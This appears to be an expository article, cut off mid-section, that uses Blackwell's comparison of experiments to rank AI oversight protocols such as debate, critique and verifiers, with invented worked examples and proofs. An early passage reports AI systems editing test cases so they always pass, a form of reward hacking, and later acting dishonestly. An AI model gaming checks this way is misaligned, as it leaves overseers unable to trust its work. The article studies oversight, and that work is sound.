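# Ranking AI oversight protocols by Blackwell's comparison of experiments

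## How can an oversight protocol be described as a statistical experiment?

An oversight protocol is a rule that specifies what evidence to get about an AI system's output, who produces that evidence and who judges it. The evidence might be a critique of an answer, the transcript of an argument between two AI models, or a pass from a checking program. Developers use the resulting judgements to decide whether to accept an output and as the reward when they train a model.

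The comparison of experiments, a branch of mathematical statistics dating from around 1950, studies when one source of evidence is better than another, whatever the evidence is used for. Oversight protocols are sources of evidence, so the theory applies to them once each protocol has been described as an experiment in the statistician's sense. That description requires more choices than one might expect.

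Overseers need protocols because they often cannot check an AI's work unaided. A person who asks a model for a long proof or a research plan may lack the knowledge or time to find a mistake. Many tasks also have fuzzy or subjective descriptions, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out, so a program cannot simply do the checking instead. Mistakes in supervision are also harmful. In slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering, AI systems often edit the test cases so that they always pass. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal. Some of these systems have gone on to act dishonestly in settings unrelated to code. Researchers call the general problem of supervising systems more capable than the supervisor "scalable oversight".

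### The main protocols

In direct judgement, the judge, a person or a model, reads the question and the answer and decides without help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) used direct judgement as its baseline. A weaker language model read a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems, and the weaker model's votes became the stronger model's reward.

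In consultancy, one AI argues to the judge for one answer, with no opponent, and the judge can usually ask it questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran each question twice, with the consultant arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. They also studied an "open" version, in which the consultant argues for the answer the model would give anyway. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge.

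In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer before the judge decides. The main protocol in the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues is a form of critique, although they call it debate. One model writes a solution, a critic criticizes it in at most 150 words, and the judge reads both.

In debate, two AIs argue against each other before the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave two copies of one model opposite statements to defend, with three turns each of about 100 words. The difference between debate and critique may matter little when nobody is training the models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals left the judge's performance essentially unchanged.

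Pairwise comparison requires less from the judge, who sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one without scoring either. Developers who train chatbots on human preferences collect much of their data this way.

In verifier-based oversight, a program or model checks an output and returns a pass or a fail. The verifier might be a test suite for code or a script that compares a final answer with a reference answer. A pass means only that the output got through the check, as the edited test cases illustrate.

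### States, signals and losses

The state is the unknown fact the overseer wants to learn. In the simplest case it has two values, "the answer is right" and "the answer is wrong". The signal is what the overseer sees. An experiment is a table that gives the probability of each signal in each state. Blackwell (1951) defined the term in essentially this way in *Comparison of Experiments*, as one probability distribution over observations for each state.

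Take a protocol, call it A, whose judge accepts right answers with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.3. (The figures are invented.) As an experiment it looks like this:

| State | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each row adds up to 1. Anyone who has counted the right and wrong answers a judge accepted and rejected can build this table by dividing each count by its row total. Kenton and colleagues already treat their judge as a classifier with a two-by-two grid of such counts.

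The prior, which is the probability of each state before the signal arrives, is separate from the table. If 60% of answers are right, an acceptance from protocol A raises the probability that the answer is right to 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82, and a rejection lowers it to about 0.18. Most summary scores depend on both the table and the prior. Protocol A's accuracy is 80% when half the answers are right and 88% when nine in ten are, even though the judge behaves identically in both cases. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues chose partly because it is less affected by unbalanced classes than accuracy is, also changes, from 0.61 in the first case to 0.49 in the second.

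A loss is a number that measures how bad an action is in a given state, and a decision rule assigns an action to each signal, possibly at random. Suppose a developer can release an answer or hold it back. Holding back a right answer has a loss of 1, releasing a wrong one has a loss of 4, and the other two outcomes have a loss of 0. If the judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, the rule "release only what the judge accepts" has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 when the answer is right and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 when it is wrong. Blackwell called the list of expected losses, one for each state, a loss vector, which here is (0.1, 1.2).

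If 60% of answers are right, following the judge gives an average loss of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.54. Holding back every answer gives a loss of 0.60, so the developer does slightly better with protocol A than without it. If only 50% are right, following the judge gives an average loss of 0.65 and holding back every answer gives 0.50, so the developer does better to ignore protocol A.

Whether a protocol is useful depends on the prior and the losses, which vary between users, while the table is the same for all of them. Blackwell's theorem gives the condition under which one table is at least as good as another for every prior and every loss.

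### The transcript and the verdict

Protocol A's signal is the judge's verdict, so the judge is part of the experiment. One can also define the experiment to end before the judge reaches a verdict.

In the transcript experiment, the signal is everything the judge sees: the question, the answer, and any arguments or critiques. The judge is the decision maker, and the verdict is the judge's action. In the verdict experiment, the signal is only the judge's verdict, either accept or reject. The decision maker is the developer, who uses the verdict to decide whether to release an output, reward a model or retrain it.

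A made-up example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a critique protocol yields three recognisable sorts of transcript:

| State | No flaw found | Flaw alleged but disputed | Flaw demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A judge who thinks right and wrong answers are equally likely, and who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, accepts an answer unless the critic has demonstrated a flaw. This judge accepts right answers with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.3, as in protocol A. The earlier developer, who has the same even prior, would ignore these verdicts and hold back every answer, for an expected loss of 0.50. A judge who read the transcripts with the developer's losses in mind would release only the answers in which the critic found no flaw, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1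 × 4 = 0.40. The developer can't do this from the first judge's verdicts, because they don't distinguish those answers from the others that the judge accepts.

Lumping signals together is a simple case of garbling, which is any processing of a signal, random or not, that does not depend on the state. If the judge only garbles the transcript, the verdict can never be worth more than the transcript. But a judge who knows the subject may reject a wrong answer even where the critic found nothing, and then the verdict carries information that the three-column table lacks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) allows for this by treating human decisions as a separate signal, alongside the data and the AI's predictions.

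The columns also group transcripts by features a judge can recognise. Someone with unlimited time to compute could determine whether an answer to a mathematics question is right from the exact text of the question and answer, and would not need a critic.

Related work also distinguishes the quality of a signal or check from how well a person uses it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the reduction in expected loss from using it optimally, and adds that people may misread an AI's recommendation or give it the wrong weight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A verdict experiment contains both errors, and its table alone cannot show which one caused a bad row.

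### What must be fixed first

A description such as "two AIs argue and a human decides" does not determine any probabilities until four things are specified. The fourth matters only for verdicts.

The first step is to define the states, and there is more than one way to do it. Kenton and colleagues had their judge rule on the final answer and disregard the reasoning, so a lucky guess counts as correct. A developer who cares about sound reasoning would assign the same outputs to different states.

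*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives an example that shows why the choice of state matters. In a protocol the paper calls OpenTrust, the AI picks an answer to a yes-or-no question and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would make judges very accurate while providing no oversight. If the state is whether the AI's answer is right, the judge accepts with probability 1 in both rows of the table, and the verdict carries no information. The AI's choice becomes an excellent signal if the state is instead which of the two answers is correct, because it matches the correct answer with probability of about 0.9. But that probability reflects the model's honesty and would no longer hold if the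 model chose differently.

The specification therefore has to cover the AIs' behaviour by stating which models are used, what instructions they get and how much training they have had. Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for their critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The written protocol is the same in both cases, but there is no reason to expect both prompts to produce the same table.

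Each row also depends on the distribution of tasks, because it is an average over many questions. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat direct judgement on reading tasks where the debaters could see an article and the judge could not, and gave mixed results elsewhere. Judges also did worse when the consultant argued for a wrong answer it had picked than when it argued for one the experimenters had assigned. The researchers guess that the questions a strong model gets wrong by itself are harder than average. If so, a table measured with assigned answers will overstate how well the protocol works when models choose their own.

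When the signal is a verdict, the description of the experiment must also specify the judge. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for all their debaters and varied the judge. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges, roughly half of whom started with a false belief about the topic, from 41.3% to 57.6%. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance (p = 0.068). The description must also specify how the verdict is recorded. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per answer and used the share of favourable votes, so their signal has nine possible values, while protocol A's has two.

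### Where the ideas come from, and whether anyone has joined them

In 1951, Blackwell took the basic idea from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, who called one experiment more informative than another if it lets a statistician attain every expected loss that the other allows. He showed that an experiment is more informative than any garbling of it, proved the converse for two states, and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with settling the general case for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removed that restriction. He also noted that with two states the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, whose probabilities in protocol A are 0.1 and 0.3.

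In a 1964 paper, Lucien Le Cam turned the yes-or-no question of whether one experiment can be used to simulate another into a question of degree. His measure, called deficiency, is the error that remains in the best possible simulation. Delatte's *Le Cam's comparison of experiments* traces deficiency back to Blackwell and his predecessors.

The oversight literature developed separately. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and let the debaters choose what to argue for. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) suggested grading debate designs by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer.

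Eight literature searches in late 2026 found no published ranking of oversight protocols by Blackwell's order or by deficiency, though this is well short of proof that none exists. The closest work is Liu's *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), a mostly mathematical paper with an appendix on monitoring an AI agent. The state is either honest execution or one of two kinds of misconduct, and the overseer either leaves the agent running or audits it. In the toy example, one monitor separates every pair of states better than another, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but gives the overseer a lower average payoff (0.67 against 0.71) because the two kinds of misconduct push its signal in opposite directions and cancel out. Liu does not compare debate with critique or any other protocol.

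Other recent papers apply the same tools to related questions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses Blackwell's criterion to compare people's judgements before and after they work with an AI. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) bounds the deficiency between human survey-style responses and a language model's estimates of them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) has a garbling result about the scores used to evaluate AI systems. The passage on alignment in Paxton's *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is about what an AI system knows.

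The closest thing to a general ranking of protocols measures how strongly they reward an AI for arguing for the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues score a protocol by the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer when the AI argues for it, minus the same quantity for the false answer. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. This measure of incentives can differ sharply from a measure of information. A judge who gave 0.3 to every true answer and 0.6 to every false one would score −0.69, which is very bad for training because the AI does better by arguing for the false answer. But a developer who knew the pattern could use the judge's probabilities to tell true answers from false ones every time.

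## When is one protocol better than another for every decision?

Suppose a developer who uses protocol A is considering two replacements. Protocol B's judge accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Protocol C's judge accepts 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Protocol | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.05 |

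B looks worse than A on both counts. C is harder to compare with A, because it blocks more wrong answers but also more right ones. The developer may use the same verdicts to decide which answers to release, how much to reward a model and which outputs a person should audit, so it would like a protocol that is at least as good as the others for every use. Blackwell's theorem and the general tests below are published results. The three protocols are invented, and the calculations with them are new.

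### Blackwell's theorem

B is a garbling of A because someone who had A's verdicts could reproduce B's acceptance probabilities by flipping each verdict with probability 0.25. They would then accept right answers with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70 and wrong ones with probability 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40. B would still count as a garbling of A if its judge worked differently, for example by using a different model that fails on different questions, because the probabilities match.

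Dominance compares using one protocol alone with using the other alone. Even if A dominates B, a developer who can run both may gain from adding B to A if B's judge catches mistakes that A's judge misses. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes the same point with two noisy measurements of one quantity. The noisier measurement is a garbling of the more precise one, but it still adds information if the two errors are independent.

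For the general definition, let p(s | θ) be the probability of signal s in state θ under a protocol P, and q(t | θ) the probability of signal t under a protocol Q. Q is a garbling of P if there is a table g(t | s), with no negative entries and with rows that add up to 1, such that

q(t | θ) = Σₛ p(s | θ) g(t | s) for every state θ and every signal t.

The same g must work in every state.

Blackwell's theorem covers experiments with finitely many states and signals. It makes these three conditions equivalent:

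1. Q is a garbling of P.
2. For every prior and every loss, P's Bayes risk is no higher than Q's. (The Bayes risk is the lowest expected loss that any decision rule can reach.)
3. For every prior, the beliefs that P's signals produce are a mean-preserving spread of the beliefs that Q's signals produce.

When they hold, P dominates Q.

The third condition is easiest to see with numbers. If right and wrong answers are equally likely beforehand, these are the beliefs that each verdict leaves behind:

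| Protocol | Chance of acceptance | Belief that the answer is right after acceptance | Belief after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.325 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

A's judge accepts 60% of all answers, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. After B accepts an answer, a user believes it is right with probability 7/11, or about 0.64. If B's verdicts came from randomly flipping some of A's, then learning A's verdict would move that belief to 0.75 with probability 9/11 and to 0.125 with probability 2/11. The weighted average of these two beliefs is still 7/11. The same holds after a rejection, so learning A's verdict spreads out the user's beliefs without changing their mean.

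One prior is enough for the check, provided it gives every state a positive probability. Doubling a state's prior probability has the same effect on a decision as doubling every loss in that state, so a condition that covers all losses also covers the other priors. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) notes that the equivalence needs further technical conditions when there are infinitely many states, but a table of judge verdicts has only a few states. The theorem also assumes that users update by Bayes' rule, and *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (Yang and Yang, 2026) shows that it holds under hardly any other way of updating.

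### The proof

That a garbling can never be better takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose Q is a garbling of P, and take any decision rule d for Q's signals, with L(θ, d(t)) the loss from following it in state θ after signal t. A user of P can copy this rule. On seeing s, the user draws a signal t with the probabilities g(t | s) and takes the action d(t). The expected loss in state θ is

Σₛ p(s | θ) Σₜ g(t | s) L(θ, d(t)) = Σₜ q(t | θ) L(θ, d(t)).

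Swapping the order of the sums and applying the definition of a garbling shows that the two sides are equal. The right-hand side is the expected loss of Q's user, so P's user can match the expected loss of any rule for Q in every state, and therefore on average under any prior. P may also allow better rules, so its Bayes risk is at most Q's. If d randomises, the same argument works with L as the average loss over d's random choices.

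The converse is harder to prove because we must show that a garbling exists using only comparisons of losses. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* uses a separation argument. Suppose no garbling turns P into Q, and consider the set of all tables that garblings of P can produce using Q's signals. This set is convex because a random mixture of two garblings is itself a garbling. It is also closed and bounded, and it does not contain Q's table. The separating hyperplane theorem therefore gives a number v(t, θ) for each signal t and state θ such that the total Σ v(t, θ) q(t | θ) is strictly larger than the corresponding total for any table in the set.

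Those numbers define a decision problem in which the actions are named after Q's signals, v(t, θ) is the payoff from action t in state θ, and all states are equally likely. A user of Q who always takes the action named by the signal earns more than any user of P can. Such a problem exists whenever Q is not a garbling of P, so if no decision favours Q, then Q must be a garbling of P.

Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, derives the garbling from a game. One player picks a decision rule for P, and the opponent picks a loss to make P perform as badly as possible relative to Q. If for each loss there is a rule for P that does at least as well as Q, the minimax theorem guarantees a single rule that does so for every loss. When the actions are Q's signals, that rule is the garbling.

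The condition on beliefs connects garbling to expected loss. If Q is a garbling of P, each belief Q leads to is an average of beliefs P leads to, as in the example of A and B. For each action, expected loss is a straight-line function of the belief. The lowest expected loss is the minimum of these functions, so it is concave, and its average over P's more spread-out beliefs is no higher than its average over Q's.

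### Why A and C have no ranking

To turn A into C, a garbling needs two numbers: the probability x of accepting when A accepts, and the probability y of accepting when A rejects. They must satisfy

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.6 and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.05.

The only solution is x ≈ 0.69 and y = −0.225, but y is a probability and can't be negative. Going from C to A, the equations are 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.9 and 0.05x + 0.95y = 0.3. Their only solution has x ≈ 1.34, which is too large to be a probability. Neither protocol is a garbling of the other, so by Blackwell's theorem each is strictly better than the other for some decision.

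The strength of the individual verdicts explains why. An acceptance from C multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.6/0.05 = 12, while an acceptance from A only triples them. Mixing A's verdicts cannot produce evidence stronger than A's strongest verdict. A's rejections are stronger than C's, however, dividing the odds by 7 rather than about 2.4.

The next table gives the lowest expected loss for each protocol when right and wrong answers are equally likely. The loss from a false rejection is 1, and the loss from a false acceptance varies.

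| Cost of a false acceptance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A is right 80% of the time and C 77.5%, so A has the lower expected loss when both mistakes carry a loss of 1. If a false acceptance instead carries a loss of c, the expected loss is 0.05 + 0.15c from following A's judge and 0.20 + 0.025c from following C's, so C is better once c exceeds 1.2. From c = 3 upwards, A's user does best to hold back every answer, for an expected loss of 0.50. C's verdicts remain useful until c reaches 12. The developer from the earlier example, for whom releasing a wrong answer carries a loss of 4, had no use for A's verdicts but would cut the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.30 with C's.

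With other priors, the comparison depends on c multiplied by the odds that an answer is wrong. If 60% of answers are right, those odds are 2 to 3, and C is better once c exceeds 1.8. If 90% are right, c has to exceed 10.8. The better protocol may therefore change as a developer's model improves, even if neither judge changes.

### The ROC test

When there are only two states, such as an answer being right or wrong, a graph can show whether one protocol is better than another for every decision. Suppose the developer can release an answer or hold it back. Each decision rule is a point on the graph, with the share of wrong answers it releases on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers it releases on the vertical axis. The best available points form the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve.

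A's curve has corners at (0, 0) for releasing nothing, (0.3, 0.9) for following the judge and (1, 1) for releasing everything. Randomised decisions give the points on the straight lines between them. For example, releasing a random third of the answers that A's judge accepts gives (0.1, 0.3).

With two states, one experiment dominates another exactly when its region of achievable points contains the other's (Goela and Raginsky, 2018, *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures*). This means the dominating protocol's curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere.

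A dominating protocol has a higher curve, because its user can copy every rule the other protocol allows. Conversely, a higher curve means a lower Bayes risk in every problem with two actions, because for any prior and any losses the best rule lies somewhere on the curve. This result extends to problems with more actions. With two states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and the lowest expected loss is a concave, piecewise linear function of that number. Any such function is a straight line plus a sum of simple kinks, each corresponding to a problem with two actions. A protocol that does at least as well on every kink therefore does at least as well on the sum. Blackwell defined weaker comparisons that consider only problems with a fixed number of actions, and showed that with two states they all agree with the full comparison.

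When 40% of wrong answers get through, A's curve reaches 0.91, C's reaches 0.75 and B's reaches 0.70, so A and C both dominate B. C dominates B even though B accepts more right answers in the first table, because someone using C can randomise. If they release everything C's judge accepts, plus a random 37% of what it rejects, they release 40% of wrong answers and 75% of right ones.

The curves of A and C cross where about 22% of wrong answers are released. Below that rate, C releases more of the right answers. A developer who can tolerate releasing only 5% of wrong answers could release one in six of the answers A's judge accepts, and so would release 15% of right answers, compared with 60% under C.

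Richer signals add corners to the curve. The critique transcripts described earlier, which come in three recognisable sorts, have corners at (0.1, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9). Their curve is never below A's, because A's verdicts are a garbling of the transcripts. But when 5% of wrong answers are accepted, their curve reaches only 0.30, which is below C's, so even the transcripts do not dominate C's bare verdicts.

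QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes an equivalent check, which compares the areas under the protocols' cumulative distributions of beliefs. The dominating protocol must have at least as much area up to every point between 0 and 1. At an even prior, A has the larger area up to a belief of 0.3 (0.07 against almost 0), but C has the larger area up to 0.75 (0.31 against 0.25), so neither dominates the other.

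### More than two states

An overseer often wants to know more than whether an answer is right. There may be a difference between an honest slip and a deliberately planted error. With three or more states a belief is no longer a single number, the argument about kinks fails, and a curve can't settle the matter. A computer can search for the garbling instead. The unknowns are the entries g(t | s), and the conditions on them are all linear:

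- g(t | s) ≥ 0 for every s and t;
- Σₜ g(t | s) = 1 for every s;
- Σₛ p(s | θ) g(t | s) = q(t | θ) for every θ and t.

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. If two protocols each record one of nine vote counts and there are three states, it has 81 unknowns and 36 equations. Van Rooyen gives a version that minimises the total mismatch between the two sides of the last line, weighted by a prior. If the prior gives every state a positive probability, P dominates Q exactly when the minimum is zero. A positive minimum measures how far P is from dominating Q, and the next section discusses its size for A and C.

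If the search finds no garbling, the programme's dual solution gives the separating numbers v(t, θ) from the proof, and these define a specific decision for which Q is better. The developer therefore gets either a garbling or a counterexample to examine.

Liu proved a shortcut for cases where P has as many signals as there are states. If no column of P's table is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have only one solution, and we only need to check that none of its entries is negative. The calculation for A and C used this shortcut with two states.

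Comparing the states two at a time is not enough. Liu's main counterexample has three states and two signals:

| State | Chance of signal 1 under P | Chance of signal 1 under Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 11/15 |

If only states 0 and 1 were possible, flipping P's signal with probability 1/3 would reproduce Q. If only states 0 and 2 were possible, the flipping probability would have to be 1/9. Some garbling also works for states 1 and 2, but no single garbling works for all three states. Suppose state 0 has probability 1/2, the other two have 1/4 each, and the overseer only wants to know whether the state is 0. P's signal is then useless, because the chances of each signal under states 1 and 2 average to 1/2, the same as under state 0. The overseer is right half the time with P and 53% of the time with Q.

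### Why accuracy and mutual information cannot prove dominance

At an even prior, A scores higher than C on the usual summary measures. Its accuracy is 0.80, against 0.775 for C. Its verdict also has higher mutual information with the state, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the state from seeing the verdict, at 0.296 bits against 0.281. But C is still the better protocol for anyone to whom a false acceptance is between 1.2 and 12 times as bad as a false rejection.

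Each score corresponds to a single decision problem. If the user makes the best use of the verdict, accuracy is one minus the Bayes risk when every mistake has a loss of 1. Van Rooyen derives mutual information in the same way, from a problem in which the user states a probability for each state and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true one. Dominance requires doing at least as well in every problem, so doing better in one can't establish it, but doing worse in one rules it out. If C had scored higher than A on mutual information at any prior, A could not have dominated C.

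Two verifiers can tie on both scores without either being better for every decision. For example, a proof checker might never pass a wrong proof but fail 10% of right ones, while a test suite might never fail a right program but pass 10% of wrong ones. If half of what each one checks is right, both are 95% accurate and have the same mutual information. The proof checker is better if false acceptances do more harm, and the test suite is better if false rejections do. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) uses a pair with these probabilities, though its example is not about verifiers.

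Their main example translates well to oversight. Suppose a quarter of answers are right, three eighths contain a harmless error and three eighths a harmful one. Two protocols both accept every right answer. The even-handed protocol rejects two thirds of each kind of wrong answer, while the nitpicking protocol rejects all the harmless errors but only a third of the harmful ones. Both reject two thirds of wrong answers overall, so their tables are identical if the only states are "right" and "wrong".

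The nitpicking protocol has more than twice as much mutual information with the three states as the even-handed protocol, 0.66 bits against 0.31, because it identifies harmless errors so well. But suppose the overseer scores 1 for accepting a right answer or rejecting a harmful error, and nothing for either decision on a harmless error. The overseer then averages 0.5 with the even-handed protocol and 0.375 with the nitpicking one, because much of the nitpicking protocol's information is about harmless errors, where the decision doesn't affect the score.

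One protocol can have more mutual information with the state than another at every prior and still be worse for some decisions. Rauh and colleagues point out that researchers already knew of such pairs. An example needs only two states. Take a verifier that settles the question with certainty 60% of the time and otherwise returns "don't know", and a judge that gives the correct verdict 90% of the time in either state. The verifier has more mutual information with the state at every prior, with 0.60 bits to the judge's 0.53 at an even prior. Yet at that even prior, someone who relies on the judge is right 90% of the time, while someone who relies on the verifier and guesses when it returns "don't know" is right only 80% of the time.

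With two states, one protocol dominates another if its users can be at least as accurate as the other's users at every prior, because varying the prior covers every problem with two actions. But an accuracy figure from one benchmark covers only one prior, the benchmark's mixture of right and wrong answers.

### How common are incomparable pairs?

When protocols return only "accept" or "reject" and an answer is either right or wrong, incomparable pairs are common but a minority. Suppose a protocol accepts wrong answers with probability x and right ones with probability y. The protocols it dominates fill a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (x, y), (1, 1) and (1 − x, 1 − y), whose area is |x − y|. If both probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the average area is 1/3. Each protocol in a random pair therefore has a 1/3 chance of dominating the other, so two thirds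 of pairs can be ranked and the remaining third are incomparable.

Adding a third state makes dominance much rarer. Suppose A accepts planted errors with probability 0.5, and its figures for right answers and honest slips stay the same. Flipping its verdicts with probability 0.25 leaves this at 0.5, so A dominates a three-state version of B that also accepts planted errors with probability 0.5. If B's figure were 0.51, no garbling would work, because the other two states already fix the flipping probability. For accept-or-reject protocols with three or more states, dominance requires an exact relationship between the two tables, which a randomly chosen pair has essentially no chance of satisfying. The same is true whenever the protocol that is supposed to dominate has fewer signals than there are states.

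The decision that keeps A from dominating B in this example is odd, though. The overseer has to pick out planted errors when one third of the other answers are right and two thirds are honest mistakes, and B is only slightly better at this. A protocol can fail to dominate another without being much worse for any decision.

More signals make a ranking unlikely even with two states. Jain, Kwan and Michelen (2024), in *Entangled states are typically incomparable*, studied a question from quantum physics that is mathematically equivalent to a special case of this one. In that case, each protocol has n signals, which are all equally likely when the answer is right and have uniformly random probabilities when it is wrong. One protocol then dominates another exactly when its list of probabilities for wrong answers majorises the other's, meaning that for every k, its k largest entries add up to at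 least as much as the other's k largest. They proved that the chance of one protocol dominating the other tends to zero as n grows. Earlier simulations by other researchers suggest that this chance shrinks roughly like n to the power −0.41, so ten times as many signals would reduce it to about 40% of its previous value. Real transcripts are not random in this way, but there are a great many possible ones.

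Repeating two protocols sometimes makes it possible to rank them. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) studies when many independent runs of one experiment dominate equally many runs of another. The verifier that sometimes abstains and the 90% judge are a simple case. The verifier dominates when its chance of never settling the question is at most twice the error rate of the judge's combined verdicts at an even prior. With one run, that chance is 0.40 and twice the judge's error rate is 0.20, so the verifier doesn't dominate. With two runs the figures are 0.16 and 0.20, so it does. With three they are 0.064 and 0.056, so it doesn't. With four or more runs, the verifier always dominates.

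A and C never become comparable in this way. After n independent runs, C's strongest evidence that an answer is right multiplies the odds by 12ⁿ, compared with 3ⁿ for A. A's strongest evidence that the answer is wrong divides the odds by 7ⁿ, compared with about 2.4ⁿ for C. Independence is also hard to achieve with AI judges. Eight verdicts sampled from one model on the same answer, as in the study by Kenton and colleagues, are likely to share that model's blind spots.

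## What can be said when neither protocol dominates?

A developer learns little from knowing that protocols A and C have no ranking. C might be so close to A that choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference, or A might be better only for decisions the developer will never face. The developer can learn more in three ways: by measuring how far each protocol falls short of the other, by considering fewer decisions, or by comparing many verdicts instead of one. As before, the general theorems are published results and the calculations for the invented protocols are new.

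### How well one protocol can imitate another

Someone who has A's verdicts but wants C's can process A's verdicts to resemble C's as closely as possible. Le Cam's deficiency is the error that remains. In a single state, the error is the total variation distance between the imitation and the original, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of signals. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The deficiency takes the worst state for each garbling g and then the best garbling:

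δ(P, Q) = min over g of max over θ of ½ Σₜ |Σₛ p(s | θ) g(t | s) − q(t | θ)|.

δ(P, Q) measures how poorly Q can be reproduced from P, so it can differ from δ(Q, P). It is zero exactly when P dominates Q. The larger of δ(P, Q) and δ(Q, P) is the Le Cam distance, which *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) describes as an indicator of how much is lost in reconstructing each experiment from the other. If the distance between two statistical models shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, statisticians can solve a problem in the simpler model and transfer the solution to the more complicated one.

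With only two signals, the total variation distance is the difference between two acceptance probabilities. Suppose the user imitates C by accepting with probability x when A accepts and y when A rejects. The user then accepts right answers with probability 0.9x + 0.1y and wrong ones with probability 0.3x + 0.7y, while C accepts them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.05.

An exact match would need a negative y, so the best allowed value is y = 0. A larger x brings the imitation closer to C on right answers but takes it further away on wrong ones. The larger of the two errors is smallest when they are equal:

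0.6 − 0.9x = 0.3x − 0.05, so x = 0.65/1.2 ≈ 0.542.

The imitation accepts 48.75% of right answers and 16.25% of wrong ones. It misses C by 0.1125 in both states. If the shortfall on right answers has weight 1/4 and the excess on wrong answers has weight 3/4, their weighted average is 0.1125 + 0.5y for every x. The larger error can't be smaller than this average, so no other choice does better and δ(A, C) = 0.1125.

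In the other direction, C's user best imitates A by accepting everything C accepts plus a share y of what it rejects. The two errors are equal when 0.3 − 0.4y = 0.95y − 0.25, which gives y ≈ 0.407. The imitation accepts 76.3% of right answers and 43.7% of wrong ones, and δ(C, A) ≈ 0.137.

The same calculation works for protocol B, which both A and C dominate:

| Protocol doing the imitating | Imitating A | Imitating B | Imitating C |
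|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| B | 0.167 | 0 | 0.186 |
| C | 0.137 | 0 | 0 |

For comparison, someone with no evidence can imitate A with an error of 0.30 and C with an error of 0.275 by accepting answers at random. A's verdicts therefore remove about three fifths of the error in imitating C, and C's remove a little over half of the error in imitating A, so neither protocol is a close substitute for the other.

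### What the deficiency guarantees

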